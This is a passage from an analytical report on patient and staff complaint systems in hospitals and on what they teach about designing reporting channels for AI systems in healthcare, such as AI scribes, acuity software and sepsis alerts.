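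In about a quarter of the shared events, the two accounts fitted together. One patient wrote that she had waited two months for a diagnosis after a scan, and the staff report explained that nobody had alerted the urologist. In 46% of them the accounts conflicted. After one fall, staff wrote that the patient kept walking around despite several attempts to put him back in bed, and the patient wrote that a nurse had refused to help him to the toilet. (Both could be true.)

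The study by Van Dael and colleagues shows that an investigator with only one of the records would have missed a great deal. It doesn't show that patients are more accurate than staff, because the researchers did not try to establish who was right. The 60% figure also can't be extended to incidents in general, since people who think they came to serious harm are more likely to complain.

Studies of hospitals outside London suggest a similar pattern. *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals Using Incident-Reporting Systems* (De Feijter, de Grave and colleagues, 2012) sorted staff reports and complaints at one Dutch hospital by type of problem. Diagnosis accounted for 0.8% of the items in staff reports and 9.7% of those in complaints. The figure was 16% in a third source, reviews by doctors and nurses of the files of patients who had died. These reviews yielded only 51 items,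 all from deaths, but they suggest that diagnostic errors were real and that staff reports were leaving them out. *Patients identification and reporting of unsafe events at six hospitals in Japan* (2012) found that the hospitals' own systems had picked up only 17.1% of the unsafe events that inpatients described to researchers.

### Procedures that fail without hostile staff

Martin, Chew and Dixon-Woods (2021), in *Why do systems for responding to concerns and complaints so often fail*, attribute these failures to how complaint procedures work rather than to staff who don't want to hear bad news. They drew on 88 interviews with people who had raised or answered concerns at six NHS organisations, including hospitals, mental health services and an ambulance service. Many of those who had raised concerns, staff as well as patients, felt dismissed and had to keep pushing to get an answer. The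 procedures worked well for complaints that were simple and easy to categorise, but badly for those that involved several services or didn't match any remedy the organisation had planned for.

Martin and colleagues explain the pattern using the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas's concept of functional rationality, which means organising what people do around a system's set goals, such as closing each case by a deadline. Habermas contrasts it with communicative action, in which people exchange reasons until they understand each other. A complaints department run on functional rationality has a category, a pathway and a scripted letter for each kind of problem. This works for a lost hearing aid. But if a woman complains that her father got steadily worse on three wards and that nobody listened to her, the department might split her complaint into three and send each part to a ward manager.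 Each manager might truthfully reply that the ward followed its protocol. All the staff would have done their jobs properly, but nobody would have examined her father's decline across the three wards or why she wasn't listened to.

If this is right, replacing the staff would change little, because their successors would use the same forms. Martin and colleagues want organisations to let people describe their concerns in their own words and to work out with them what would resolve the matter. Some organisations have liaison officers who keep a complaint from being split up as it moves through the system. The argument resembles Anderson's account of institutional injustice, but it concerns the type of complaint rather than the type of person who makes it.

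Van Dael, Reader and colleagues (2022), in *Do national policies for complaint handling in English hospitals support quality improvement?*, show the mechanism in detail. They interviewed 20 staff at a London trust (an NHS organisation that runs one or more hospitals) that inspectors had praised for taking complaints seriously. It is probably the same trust as in the linkage study, since the preprint by Van Dael and colleagues lists the same five sites and the same average of 1,134 complaints a year. The two studies are therefore better read as two accounts of the same trust than as independent confirmation.

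Regulations required the trust to decide whether each complaint was "well-founded". Investigators did so by checking it against hospital documents and staff statements, which they treated as the better evidence. One investigator said they would not uphold a complaint if "our opinion is completely different from theirs". Complainants rarely took part in the investigation, while the ward concerned was in regular contact with the investigator. Investigators using this method uphold complaints that match what the hospital has already written down and reject most complaints about problems it missed, of which there were many if the linkage study is any guide.

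The documents were not always independent of the dispute either. One investigator said that ward staff who expected a complaint would start writing very detailed summaries of the patient's care. This may be conscientious, but it means that one party to the dispute wrote part of the evidence with the complaint in mind.

A complaint's risk rating partly reflected administrative needs, so it was an unreliable guide to how dangerous the care had been. Staff had 45 days to investigate a medium-risk complaint and 65 days for a high-risk one, and they raised the rating when they needed more time. Complaints that involved another trust automatically became medium risk. All four administrators who had to use the national coding scheme thought it was no better. It put every problem with clinical care into one category, and the complaints manager relied on memory to notice trends.

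Only 4.4% of complaints, roughly 50 a year, led to a recommendation for local action. Some of the rest presumably needed no action, so they shouldn't all be counted as failures. Staff couldn't always tell whether the wards had carried out the recommendations. One administrator was chasing seven overdue actions and had chased most of them three times.

Procedures probably only partly determine whose complaints are heard, because a better form won't help much if the staff who read it can't get a surgeon to reply. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Making Complaints Count* found that some public bodies still had a defensive culture. Complaints teams told the ombudsman that they lacked status, and advocacy groups said the teams often seemed unable to challenge clinicians.

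### Answering one person and learning from many

Complaints departments have two jobs, and van Dael, Reader and colleagues (2020) argue in *Learning from complaints in healthcare* that hospitals have mostly designed them for only one. The paper is a realist review, meaning it examines why and in what circumstances something works, not just whether it works on average. It draws on 74 academic and 10 policy sources, plus interviews with 13 staff at a London hospital.

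The first pathway is *complaint handling*, which ends with an answer to the person who complained. People need to know how to complain and what their rights are. Some need an interpreter or an advocate, and many need a staff member to tell them that complaining is acceptable. In its answer, the hospital should address the person's particular case, explain what happened, admit responsibility where it is due, and describe what has changed. Hospitals should also publish what they do about complaints, which may persuade other people that complaining is worthwhile.

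The second pathway is *quality monitoring and improvement*, which ends with a change in care. It requires categories that match what patients write about, and trained coders who work at some distance from the wards. A central database lets analysts compare complaints with other records. They can then look for clusters in the numbers and read the letters in each cluster to find out what is going wrong. None of this has much effect unless the board takes an interest and staff don't expect to be punished.

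In the hospital where the reviewers held their interviews, replying to complaints crowded out using them to improve care. Staff had people waiting for replies, and coding the complaints felt like box-ticking. Yet across nine studies of what complainants want, improvement in care ranked highest, while money ranked low and punishment of staff lowest.

The review gives better evidence about what complaints contain than about whether the remedies it proposes work. Of the 74 academic sources, 49 analysed complaints and only four were case studies of how a hospital handles them. Another limitation is that one researcher did most of the selecting and appraising.

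### What an independent committee changed

Van Dael and colleagues recommend independent bodies to investigate complaints, so that hospitals don't investigate themselves. The Netherlands has a similar system. Since 2017, every Dutch healthcare provider has had to belong to a dispute committee, which hears complaints that the provider couldn't settle and can award up to €25,000. A committee has three or five members, usually including a lawyer as chair and representatives of patients and the medical profession.

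*Medical Dispute Committees in the Netherlands* (Dijkstra, Elbers and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with 30 patients and relatives about 26 cases. Many said they had most wanted to be heard, and many said they had not been. Two had only five to ten minutes to reduce their complaint to three main points, and felt "silenced". Others thought the committee and the doctor belonged to the same social class and spoke the same language. One woman believed the committee found her less reliable because of her mental health. In a separate survey that the paper cites, only 34% of respondents considered the committee impartial.

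Losing their cases must explain some of this. The committees had ruled 18 of the 26 complaints unfounded (69%), compared with 55% of the complaints they ruled on nationally in 2019. Dijkstra and colleagues judged six of the 26 experiences positive overall, including all three in which the complainant won outright. They say only that epistemic injustice might explain their findings.

But losing can't be the whole explanation, because a person can lose and still have had time to speak. Some participants made that distinction themselves, and several wanted to question the doctor involved, who had sent a representative instead. Many later thanked the interviewers, saying that someone had finally listened. The interviewers couldn't give them anything, but they asked open questions and let people talk for up to two hours. The study left out at least 15 volunteers with cognitive impairments, who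 may well have the most trouble getting a committee to believe them.

### Women whose reports did not count

The Cumberlege review, which the British government commissioned in 2018, examined three treatments that had harmed women or their children over several decades: hormone pregnancy tests, the epilepsy drug sodium valproate and pelvic mesh implants. *Medical misogyny* (O'Donovan, Devaney and colleagues, 2026) sets out the review's findings alongside those of six later reports on women's care. Patients told the review that clinicians had been "defensive", "dismissive" and "arrogant". They often did not know where to complain or how to report a side effect, and the health service did little long-term follow-up of patients.

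One woman asked her consultant whether a mesh implant was causing her problems. By her account, he screamed at her that he fitted hundreds a year and "you're the only person I've seen who is complaining". If he had heard only one complaint, he may have thought he had good evidence. But his count left out every woman who gave up, went to another doctor or came to believe that the pain was in her head. Suppose he had fitted 300 implants, 30 of the women had lasting pain, and only one of those 30 came back to tell him. He would have heard one complaint. Systematic follow-up could have corrected him, but the review found that the health service lacked it.

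O'Donovan and colleagues argue that many of these women suffered testimonial injustice. Some of their examples are better evidence of prejudice than a general feeling of being ignored is, because the clinician's words contain the stereotype. In a case from a 2024 parliamentary inquiry, staff wrote "anxious mother" in the notes of a pregnant woman in extreme pain who was bleeding internally. A Black woman told the Birthrights inquiry that staff had said "women like you" do not need pain relief.

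The argument doesn't show how common this is. O'Donovan and colleagues chose seven prominent reports without a systematic search, picked out passages that illustrated their theory, and made no comparison with how clinicians treat men. In a government call for evidence, 84% of nearly 100,000 respondents said a clinician had at some time not listened to them, but people with a grievance are more likely to respond to such a call.

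All inquiries of this kind also have the benefit of hindsight. The 2013 inquiry into Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust with serious failings in care, found that patients had sent in many complaints and that the system "failed to draw the necessary alarm signals from them". This shows that there were warnings, but a manager with many complaints would also want to know how many other hospitals received similar ones and had no scandal.

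### Complaints and death rates

Reader and Gillespie (2020), in *Stakeholders in safety*, asked 137 English hospital trusts for 50 anonymised complaints each, and 59 trusts supplied 2,017 usable ones. Two coders identified every problem in each complaint and graded the clinical ones from 1 to 3. Non-clinical problems, such as parking or manners, scored 0. A trust's score was the average over all its problems. For example, a trust with one wrong cancer drug (3), one small lapse in pain relief (1) and two parking problems (0 each) would score 1.

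Reader and Gillespie compared these scores with each hospital's ratio of actual deaths to the number expected given how ill its patients were. They also examined 49,302 staff survey responses and 242,859 staff incident reports. The severity of the clinical problems in complaints explained differences in death rates that the staff data did not. This is the best evidence that complaints contain information about safety, because death rates don't depend on anyone's opinion of the complaint. Gillespie and Reader later found a similar link in *Online patient feedback as a safety valve* (2022), using software to identify safety incidents in patients' online comments.

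The link between severe complaints and high mortality comes from comparing hospitals, so it can't show whether a particular complaint is true. It also doesn't establish that complaints gave early warning. A family whose relative has died unexpectedly will write a severe complaint, so high mortality could cause such complaints rather than result from the problems they describe. More than half of the trusts supplied no usable complaints, and they may have differed from the rest, even if only in how much staff time they had for removing names.

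Reader and Gillespie emphasise severity; a plain count of reports is much harder to interpret. Howell and colleagues found no significant association between how many incidents a hospital's staff reported and its death rate or patient satisfaction, but staff reported more in hospitals that encouraged reporting and less in those that punished people over incidents. The reporting rate is the rate of incidents multiplied by the share that staff report. A hospital with 10 incidents per 100 admissions where staff report 30% of them records 3. One with 4 incidents per 100 where staff report 80% records 3.2, so it looks slightly worse although it is far safer.

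Counting complaints has the same defect and also creates bad incentives. Interviewees in Van Dael's 2022 study described pressure to reduce the number of formal complaints. One, who worked for the Patient Advice and Liaison Service (PALS), which deals with informal concerns, described the aim as "we want PALS to go up and complaints to go down". A hospital can achieve that by redirecting people to PALS. Some patients who had been to PALS wrongly thought they had made a formal complaint.

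### Who complains, and how often they are mistaken

The realist review found that in several countries, people from ethnic minorities and people with less money or education complain less than their numbers would predict. Some studies found the same for older people. Some groups hardly complain at all. *'We stay silent and keep it in our hearts'* reports that patients in Malawi feared reprisals and did not trust an ombudsman who worked in the same clinic. A hospital that acted only on complaints would therefore tend to fix the problems of people who already find it easiest to get attention.

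This is hard to check for afterwards. In the English data that Howell and colleagues used, only 36% of staff reports recorded the patient's ethnicity, and 16% recorded what kind of staff member had filed the report.

For *What can patients tell us about the quality and safety of hospital care?* (2018), O'Hara, Reynolds and colleagues asked 2,471 inpatients at the bedside whether anything about their care had concerned them. About 23% described a concern. Clinicians reviewed the resulting 1,155 reports and classed 35% as safety incidents under the NHS definition, which covers unintended events that harmed a patient or could have.

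The reviewers tested patients' reports against a definition and did not check the facts, so the two in three that failed were not necessarily wrong. One failed report came from a patient who had several times received anti-sickness tablets too late to take before meals, and nothing suggests that the patient was mistaken about the timing. A Dutch verdict of "unfounded" is similarly ambiguous, since a committee may accept that something happened and still find no fault.

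None of these studies measures how often complaints are factually wrong, though some certainly are. Van Dael and colleagues note that patients can underestimate the risks of a procedure and can blame staff unjustly, as in racist complaints. So a rule that always sided with the complainant would sometimes uphold a patient's prejudiced complaint against a nurse.

### What carries over to AI systems

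The most useful lesson for judging a dispute over AI is to compare records case by case before comparing totals. For each shift that nurses objected to, HCA could compare the roster with the incident reports and any patient complaints from the same hours. Some accounts would fit together, as the scan and the missing alert did, and others would conflict, but both sides would at least be discussing the same shifts.

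Howell and colleagues' result is another reason to be cautious about the 80% drop in handoff reports that HCA cites. Still, a drop within the same hospitals is better evidence than a comparison between different hospitals.

The London trust is a warning to anyone who runs a reporting channel about checking reports against the institution's own data. If a developer closes every report that its logs don't confirm, it will find only the faults that the logs already capture. It makes more sense to treat a mismatch as a reason to look further. The developer should also record severity separately from deadlines, and no one should have a target of reducing the number of reports.

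The comparison between AI systems and hospital wards has limits, most obviously scale. The London hospital saw about 1.5 million patients a year and received 1,134 complaints, or about one for every 1,300 patients. At that rate, an AI system with 100 million users would draw about 76,000 complaints a year. Nobody could read each one as carefully as van Dael's team read a few hundred, so software would have to do some of the sorting. Scale also helps, because copies of a program share their faults, so similar reports from distant places may have a single cause. This is seldom true of complaints about two different wards.

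Hospitals also have a shared record to work from. Van Dael's team could match a complaint to a staff report because both concerned a named patient on a known date. Even so, 107 of their 909 initial matches involved the wrong patient. A person who gets bad advice from a chatbot may have no case number and not know which version of the model answered. The developer may have the conversation but not know what happened to the person afterwards. Where someone does keep the logs, investigators can use them to settle questions that a ward could not, because the logs preserve exactly what the system put out, while a ward has no transcript of what a nurse said to a patient.

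An AI system's developer is often outside the hospital. A complaints investigator in London could walk to the ward and ask questions, and still had trouble getting agreed changes made. A hospital that receives a complaint about a NarxCare score can't change the formula, and the company that can change it never meets the patient. Pelvic mesh is the closer parallel, because each surgeon saw only his own patients, the manufacturers saw none, and a woman who reported pain could be told she was the only one.

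## Getting reports from people who stay silent

The surgeon who had heard one complaint about pelvic mesh couldn't tell how many of his patients were in pain but had said nothing. The developer of an AI system that draws few complaints has the same problem, and so does an outsider who looks the system up in a public database of AI incidents.

### Six filters on the way to a public database

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes entry into such a database as a funnel with six filters. An incident has to pass all six, and healthcare cases suggest who drops out at each.

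- *Detection.* Someone has to be able to notice the harm. The Black patients whom a cost-based algorithm passed over for extra care could not, because each knew only their own care.
- *Attribution.* Someone has to recognise the harm as an AI failure. A patient who waits for hours on a short-staffed ward is more likely to blame the nurse than the scheduling software.
- *Recording.* A record has to exist and survive. This filter removes people who only mention the problem aloud, including many who can't easily write.
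- *Disclosure.* The record has to reach someone who reports it. A hospital's incident files rarely leave the hospital, and an employee who could pass them on may fear for her job.
- *Capture.* The database has to pick up the report. It may miss a story in a small local paper or in a language that few of its contributors read.
- *Scope.* The report has to fit the database's definition of an AI incident, which may exclude harm from a program that nobody calls AI.

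Several factors, including language, geography and whether the victim has a voice, bias which incidents get through the funnel, and their effects multiply. If one kind of incident is twice as likely as another to pass each of the six filters, it is 64 times as likely (2^6) to end up in the database.

Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. The harm is spread thinly, nobody affected can afford to pursue it, and no journalist writes about it. The lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. A shocking output from an American chatbot is far more likely to be recorded, because it goes viral and the company issues a statement.

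### What press coverage leaves out

Two of the best-known databases depend mostly on the news. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on volunteers, most of whom submit incidents they have read about in an article. Of its 5,866 submissions, 84% came from 123 named people. A harm therefore usually gets into the AIID only if a journalist thought it worth reporting and one of a fairly small group of readers saw the story.

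Journalists need something that happened on a particular day and a person who will talk about it. A death after months of conversation with a chatbot gives them both, but they have neither when a risk score makes thousands of pain patients wait a little longer for a prescription, unless one of those patients is willing to be named. The OECD monitor can also overcount heavily covered incidents. It groups articles within a four-day window, so one death that newspapers cover for months may appear as several incidents.

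Mengesha and colleagues' work on self-harm gives an idea of how much is missing. They wanted to know in how many US conversations a year a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. Once they had removed duplicates and general trend stories, the OECD monitor contained one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. Their estimates of the real numbers were 2.4 million and 4 million conversations. These are rough, since they extend OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. But they could be a hundred times too high and the database would still contain almost none of the conversations. (Most presumably led to no physical injury, so there was nothing for a newspaper to report.)

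A public voice may also help after an incident is published. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database and found only 48 tagged as having a public response. It reports tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI get fuller responses than individual users do, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post. It also warns that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics.

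So if a manager searches these databases for a product and finds nothing, she has learned very little about whether it is safe. An organisation with its own reporting channel can do better because it can work on the early filters directly, but to do that it has to know why people stay silent.

### Why people say nothing

Many people don't know that AI was involved, and staff may not know either. According to 格隆汇, Wells and Park found that hospitals often bring in AI tools without telling nurses what has changed. ECRI, an American patient safety nonprofit, asked 124 people, most of them leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance, whether they had encountered an AI output in the past year that they believed was wrong or misleading. The answers were 31% yes, 34% no and 35% unsure. If over a third of this group can't tell, patients will probably notice much less.

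People can also disagree about whether a tool is AI. In Firth's *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools*, Jeff Breslin, a Michigan nurse and union officer, says he walked into a patient's room without a mask because an automated handoff report didn't show that the patient had COVID. His hospital, University of Michigan Health-Sparrow, later said it had no generative AI tools. Both statements could be true, because a fairly simple program can copy fields from a patient's record into a handoff report. HCA describes Timpani as rules-based, and NarxCare's overdose model is a basic logistic regression. A form headed "Report an AI error" would put off a nurse who isn't sure whether the tool is AI. It would be better to ask about "the computer system" and let the people who run the reporting channel classify it.

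Others have *no place to report*, or don't know of one. ECRI says healthcare has no central way to track how often AI tools give wrong outputs and how often those outputs reach patients. A patient who thinks her risk score is wrong may not know whether to write to the hospital or to the company that calculates it. Staff can have the same problem. The nurse in Wells and Park's fictional composite spends a week looking for someone who can override the scheduling system and finds nobody.

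*Fear of an employer* is an old problem in hospitals. ECRI's *AI Use in Diagnostic Care, Rural Care Access* lists a culture of blame and harm that nobody recognises or reports among the top ten patient safety concerns for 2026. AI may make the fear worse, because employers also use software to monitor staff. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reports a survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals described behavioural tracking. In The Markup's *Kaiser nurses say surveillance of them is undermining healthcare* (2026), call-centre nurses say that such tools put speed and cost savings ahead of quality and safety. A nurse whose calls are timed might well wonder whether complaining about the timing will count against her. The law protects some people who report, but this encourages only nurses who know about the protection and trust it.

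Patients have a similar fear of losing care. A woman who disputes her opioid risk score has to raise it with the doctor who decides on her prescription, and she may worry that arguing will look like drug-seeking.

The last reason people stay silent is that they expect to be ignored. Becker's Hospital Review's *‘I don’t ever trust Epic to be correct’* quotes Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California: "Everybody on my unit knows the sepsis warning system is not helpful". If everybody knows, no single nurse has much reason to file a report, and an analyst might count none from that unit. UC Davis Health replied that the alert gives a probability, not a diagnosis, which is fair. But its spokesperson added that an early alert is in the interests of "any clinician who actually cares about patient outcomes". A nurse who read that could easily conclude that complaining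 was pointless. Others will report the event but leave out the software, which Dotson calls testimonial smothering.

A notice that software is in use would help people who don't know about it, but not a nurse who stays silent because she fears for her job. An organisation that gets few reports therefore has to find out why people aren't reporting before it redesigns anything. The simplest way is probably to ask people who never reported.

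### What nurses told their union

National Nurses United, the union campaigning against Timpani, surveyed more than 2,300 nurses between January and March 2024. Half said their employers used algorithms that draw on electronic health records to work out patients' acuity, meaning how ill they are and how much nursing they need. Of those nurses, 69%, or about a third of all respondents, said their own assessments clashed with the computer's. In facilities where software predicts patients' outcomes, complications or discharge needs, 40% said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement. For tools that rate things like pain or wounds from images and sound, the figure was 29%.

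When a nurse can't override the computer's score, the usage logs don't show her disagreement, so a developer who relies on them sees a score that seems uncontested. The software could record every disagreement, without anyone having to file a report, by letting nurses enter their own scores beside the computer's. Letting them overwrite the computer's score may be a bad idea, because the developer could then lose track of how good the original predictions were.

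The nurses also said that acuity software relies on notes they enter in real time, and that they fall behind with those notes when a unit is overstretched. If they are right, the software would underrate patients most when the unit is busiest, and then recommend too few nurses for the next shift. A hospital could test this by recalculating old scores once the late notes were in and seeing how much they changed. Craig Cedotal, a children's cancer nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Oakland, told the union that the score was "more a snapshot of what we've done". It left out the hours spent preparing and double-checking chemotherapy before a child arrives.

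The percentages are harder to use. National Nurses United's *Risky Business* describes the respondents as members, while Advisory Board (2024) describes them as registered nurses and members. Neither Firth nor Advisory Board explains how the union invited them or how many people didn't respond. The union represents 225,000 nurses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare*, so the respondents amount to about 1% of that number. Nurses with a grievance were probably more willing to answer. If nurses who had disagreed with the software were three times as likely to respond as those who hadn't, the true share who had disagreed would be about 43% instead of 69%. A nurse could also truthfully report a disagreement after a single case, and a disagreement doesn't show whether the nurse or the software was right.

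The union opposed AI before it ran the survey. In Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*, the union's president, Cathy Kennedy, traces this opposition to a long fight against earlier algorithmic tools that promoters had presented as an answer to nursing shortages. Many other American unions ask for a say in how employers introduce AI but don't reject it. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses call for pause on healthcare AI* reports that nearly 100 nurses gathered in Nashville in April 2024, partly to bargain over AI at HCA. When the union published its survey results in May, it called for an immediate pause on AI in healthcare. Because the union bargains over staffing, it has an obvious interest in showing that software understates how many nurses a ward needs.

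By contrast, McKinsey's *The pulse of nurses' perspectives on AI in healthcare delivery* found that 64% of surveyed nurses wanted more AI tools in their work. McKinsey advises companies on adopting technology, so it has an interest as well. The two surveys are compatible, since a nurse could want software to write up her notes and still think its acuity scores are wrong.

Hospitals and vendors replied to Becker's after the union published a set of nurses' accounts in June 2024. Epic, whose records software appeared in many of them, said that nurse input was central to its development and that its AI-powered checks for drug interactions had prevented more than 60 million potentially adverse events in 2023. That may be a real benefit, but it comes from a different tool and has no bearing on acuity scores. Kaiser said that AI "does not replace human assessment". At Keck Medicine of USC in Los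 Angeles, nurses threatened to picket over new acuity software from Oracle Health, and the leadership issued a memo saying that only a registered nurse could make the final decision on nursing hours. Most people with a complaint can't threaten a picket to get an answer.

Outside evidence on sepsis alerts largely supports the nurses. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that later evaluations found Epic's sepsis algorithm substantially less accurate than the company had advertised. Epic says that its model improved outcomes in clinical settings and that a second version performs better, so the dispute is partly about which version a hospital was running when its nurses complained.

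Wells and Park's study for the AI Now Institute can't count as independent confirmation of the survey, because all of its participants belong to the same union. Its eight focus groups averaged two nurses each. Groups that small are good for getting detailed accounts, but Wells and Park acknowledge that they can't compare one type of hospital with another. The institute also has its own commitments, and its *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* calls the research "action-oriented" and lists worker dignity among its concerns. Like the union, Wells and Park reject the idea of a nursing shortage, and they blame cost-cutting for thin staffing. HCA answered that Timpani has saved nurse managers a great deal of time, which could be true even if bedside nurses on the same ward are worse off.

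Their most practical contribution may be a list of the AI tools a nurse encounters in a typical day, which they drew from the focus groups and from industry and news sources. Their composite nurse encounters at least eight kinds of AI in one shift. A real nurse with such a list could at least name the tool she was reporting.

### Cameras in psychiatric bedrooms

Psychiatric inpatients have less power than nurses, and some cannot legally leave. Wells and Park examine three products, including Oxevision, which the British company Oxehealth developed and many NHS mental health wards have used. An infrared-sensitive camera in the patient's bedroom picks up tiny movements and changes in the skin, and software uses these to estimate pulse and breathing. Staff can check on a sleeping patient without going in and waking her.

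Oxehealth points to studies in which wards using its system had fewer falls, assaults or incidents of self-harm. A monitor that reduced these serious harms would be worth having. But people with ties to the company took part in some of this research, and it is hard to separate the camera's effect from other changes in care by comparing only a few wards.

Patients have organised a campaign, Stop Oxevision, against the cameras. They object to being filmed in their bedrooms, often without proper consent, and say it can feed paranoia or bring back memories of past abuse. They also worry that staff will look at a screen instead of coming in to talk. NHS England's 2025 guidance on digital technology in these wards emphasises consent and decisions about individual patients rather than blanket use.

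An ordinary incident form would miss the campaign's main complaint. Suppose a patient lies awake, frightened of the camera, while it measures her pulse accurately. The device hasn't malfunctioned, so a form for reporting faults has no place for her fear. If she tells the staff, they might record it as a symptom, and they also have a say in when she can go home. With this kind of system, someone should ask patients whether they accept the monitoring and how it affects them, and an advocate from outside the ward would be better placed to do so than the nurse who watches the screen.

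### Designing a channel that people will use

ECRI's Problem Reporting Network has taken reports about medical devices since 1972. In August 2026 ECRI extended it to errors and near misses involving AI. The service is free and confidential, and it gives a nurse, for example, somewhere to report a problem other than her employer. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate every report and tell the person who sent it what they found. If they identify a safety risk, ECRI issues a hazard report to manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators.

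The first thing to settle is who may report. ECRI's announcement invites healthcare organisations and clinicians, and doesn't mention patients. This is defensible, since clinicians can usually name the product and describe what it did, and ECRI can investigate every report only if there aren't too many. But a channel for clinicians alone will miss whatever happens after the patient goes home. It seems better to accept reports from anyone, then investigate the most serious ones in full and group the rest.

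*Proxies* are people who report on someone else's behalf, such as relatives, carers or advocates. Without them, a channel would receive no reports about patients who are unconscious, have severe dementia or have died. A proxy can misunderstand what happened or have her own quarrel with the hospital, so the form should record separately what she saw and what she was told. It should also record whether the patient knows about the report, if the patient is able to understand it.

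Language matters more for AI than for most hospital equipment, because many AI systems work through language. If a hospital answered its complaints line with software like the AI nurse in Wells and Park's composite, the software would probably fail the same older man again, and the records would make it look as if people with his accent had no complaints. Having a person answer the phone, with an interpreter if necessary, would avoid this. Interpreters are expensive, but a hospital that already uses them for care could use them for reports too.

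*Phone and paper* reach people who have no smartphone, or whose problem is that the app doesn't work. On the phone, a staff member can also ask what happened next, which a web form does badly. But the staff member writes down the caller's words and may tidy them up, so the caller should hear or read the report before it is filed.

An organisation can also ask people directly. When O'Hara's team asked inpatients at the bedside, almost a quarter described a concern, whereas only about one patient in 1,300 complained at the London hospital van Dael studied. The two figures measure different things, since mentioning a worry takes far less effort than writing a formal complaint. But the gap is large enough to suggest that an organisation that waits for complaints misses most of what patients would say if asked.

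*A prompt at the point of use*, like the button in HCA's handoff tool, is an easier way to ask for reports. The nurse can report an omission while she is looking at it, and the software can attach the case and the version number, which a chatbot user, for instance, would rarely know. But a prompt only reaches people at the screen, and it comes too early for harms that show up later, such as a missed diagnosis. Patients would need a second prompt some weeks after discharge. People will also learn to dismiss prompts if they see too many.

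Another drawback of the button is that a nurse who presses it is normally logged in under her own name. Anonymity would reassure her, but an investigator can't ask an anonymous reporter which patient she meant or tell her what he found. A confidential channel like ECRI's is a compromise, since the host knows who she is but keeps her name from others. Another option is to give each reporter a case number and password, so that she can answer questions and read the outcome without giving her name. Under either arrangement, the details of a report can still identify her. Few people could have described Amber Retzloff's shift with four junior colleagues, so her managers could have identified her from the roster. The host might have to hold such a report back until it can pass on several together, unless patients are in immediate danger.

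*An outside host* is most useful where people fear their employer or expect it to ignore them. It can also notice when hospitals in different states report the same fault, a pattern no single hospital could see. But it usually can't open a hospital's logs or interview its staff without permission, and it can't switch off the AI system. Hospitals therefore still need their own channel. In Healthcare Innovation's *AI for Diagnostics Tops ECRI’s Patient Safety Challenge List*, ECRI advises them to encourage staff to speak up about AI and to investigate the concerns they raise.

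Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to help it develop a way to evaluate AI devices after they go into use. Marcus Schabacker of ECRI urged hospitals that buy such devices to decide how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take a device offline.

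## Recording a report and judging its credibility

A person who reports an AI system usually tells one member of staff or fills in one form. The intake record, the first written version of her report, is often all that later assessors see. If it leaves out what she observed or makes her sound unreliable, they will probably never find out.

### One phone call, recorded two ways

Suppose a woman sees her doctor about tiredness, and an AI scribe listens to the consultation and drafts the notes. The doctor asks whether she has had chest pain, and she says no. Two weeks later she reads her notes online, finds "reports intermittent chest pain" and phones the clinic. A hurried staff member might just enter "user dissatisfied with documentation", but a careful one would fill in six fields.

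| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What she observed | The note of her 1 October appointment says she "reports intermittent chest pain". She says the doctor asked about chest pain and she answered no. |
| Harm, so far and possible | The clinic has booked a heart test she may not need. Other doctors may rely on the note. |
| What she thinks caused it | The software mixed her up with another patient. |
| System, version and time | The clinic's AI scribe, 1 October, 10:20. IT to add the version. |
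| Supporting material | A screenshot of the note. Her husband was in the room. The supplier may still have the recording. |
| What she wants | A corrected note, and to know who else received the wrong one. |

A manager who reads "user dissatisfied with documentation" could reasonably think it was about writing style and close the case. If he had the six fields, he would have the doctor correct the note and reconsider the heart test, and he would ask the supplier to keep the recording. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a similar case involving a real patient. She had agreed to AI transcription and then found a claim in a medical letter that she had taken psychedelic mushrooms, which she says she had never done.

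The first field should be free text, because standard categories work badly for unusual problems. Staff should look up the version themselves, and a supplier can usually work it out from the exact time. They should also ask what the reporter wants instead of guessing. This patient wants a correction, which takes minutes, but a clinic that assumed she wanted compensation might send her to its lawyers.

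### Why observation and explanation need separate fields

The patient could be right that the note is wrong but mistaken in blaming a mix-up. If the record said only "AI confused two patients", an investigator would search for the other patient, find nobody and close the report as unfounded, even though the note was wrong.

The same false symptom can have several causes, and the patient can't tell them apart. An investigator who has the recording, the transcript, the draft note and the final note can look for the first place where the chest pain appears:

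- If she mentions chest pain in the recording, she has misremembered, or she and the doctor understood the question differently.
- If it first appears in the transcript, the speech recognition probably missed the word "no".
- If the transcript is right and the draft is wrong, the error arose when the software summarised the conversation.
- If only the final note is wrong, the doctor or a template added the symptom.

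SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a summarising error from a test in which Sebastian Fox and three colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes. In one mock consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint but then chose a wrist brace, and the scribe's note recorded the splint as applied. An investigator who only searched the transcript for the splint would have found it and might have concluded that the note was accurate.

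The reporter's explanation still belongs in the record. It may be correct, and even a wrong explanation can point to another observation. For example, she may suspect a mix-up because the note also mentions a son she doesn't have. Staff explanations belong in the same field, because "Patient probably forgot what she said" is also a theory about the cause.

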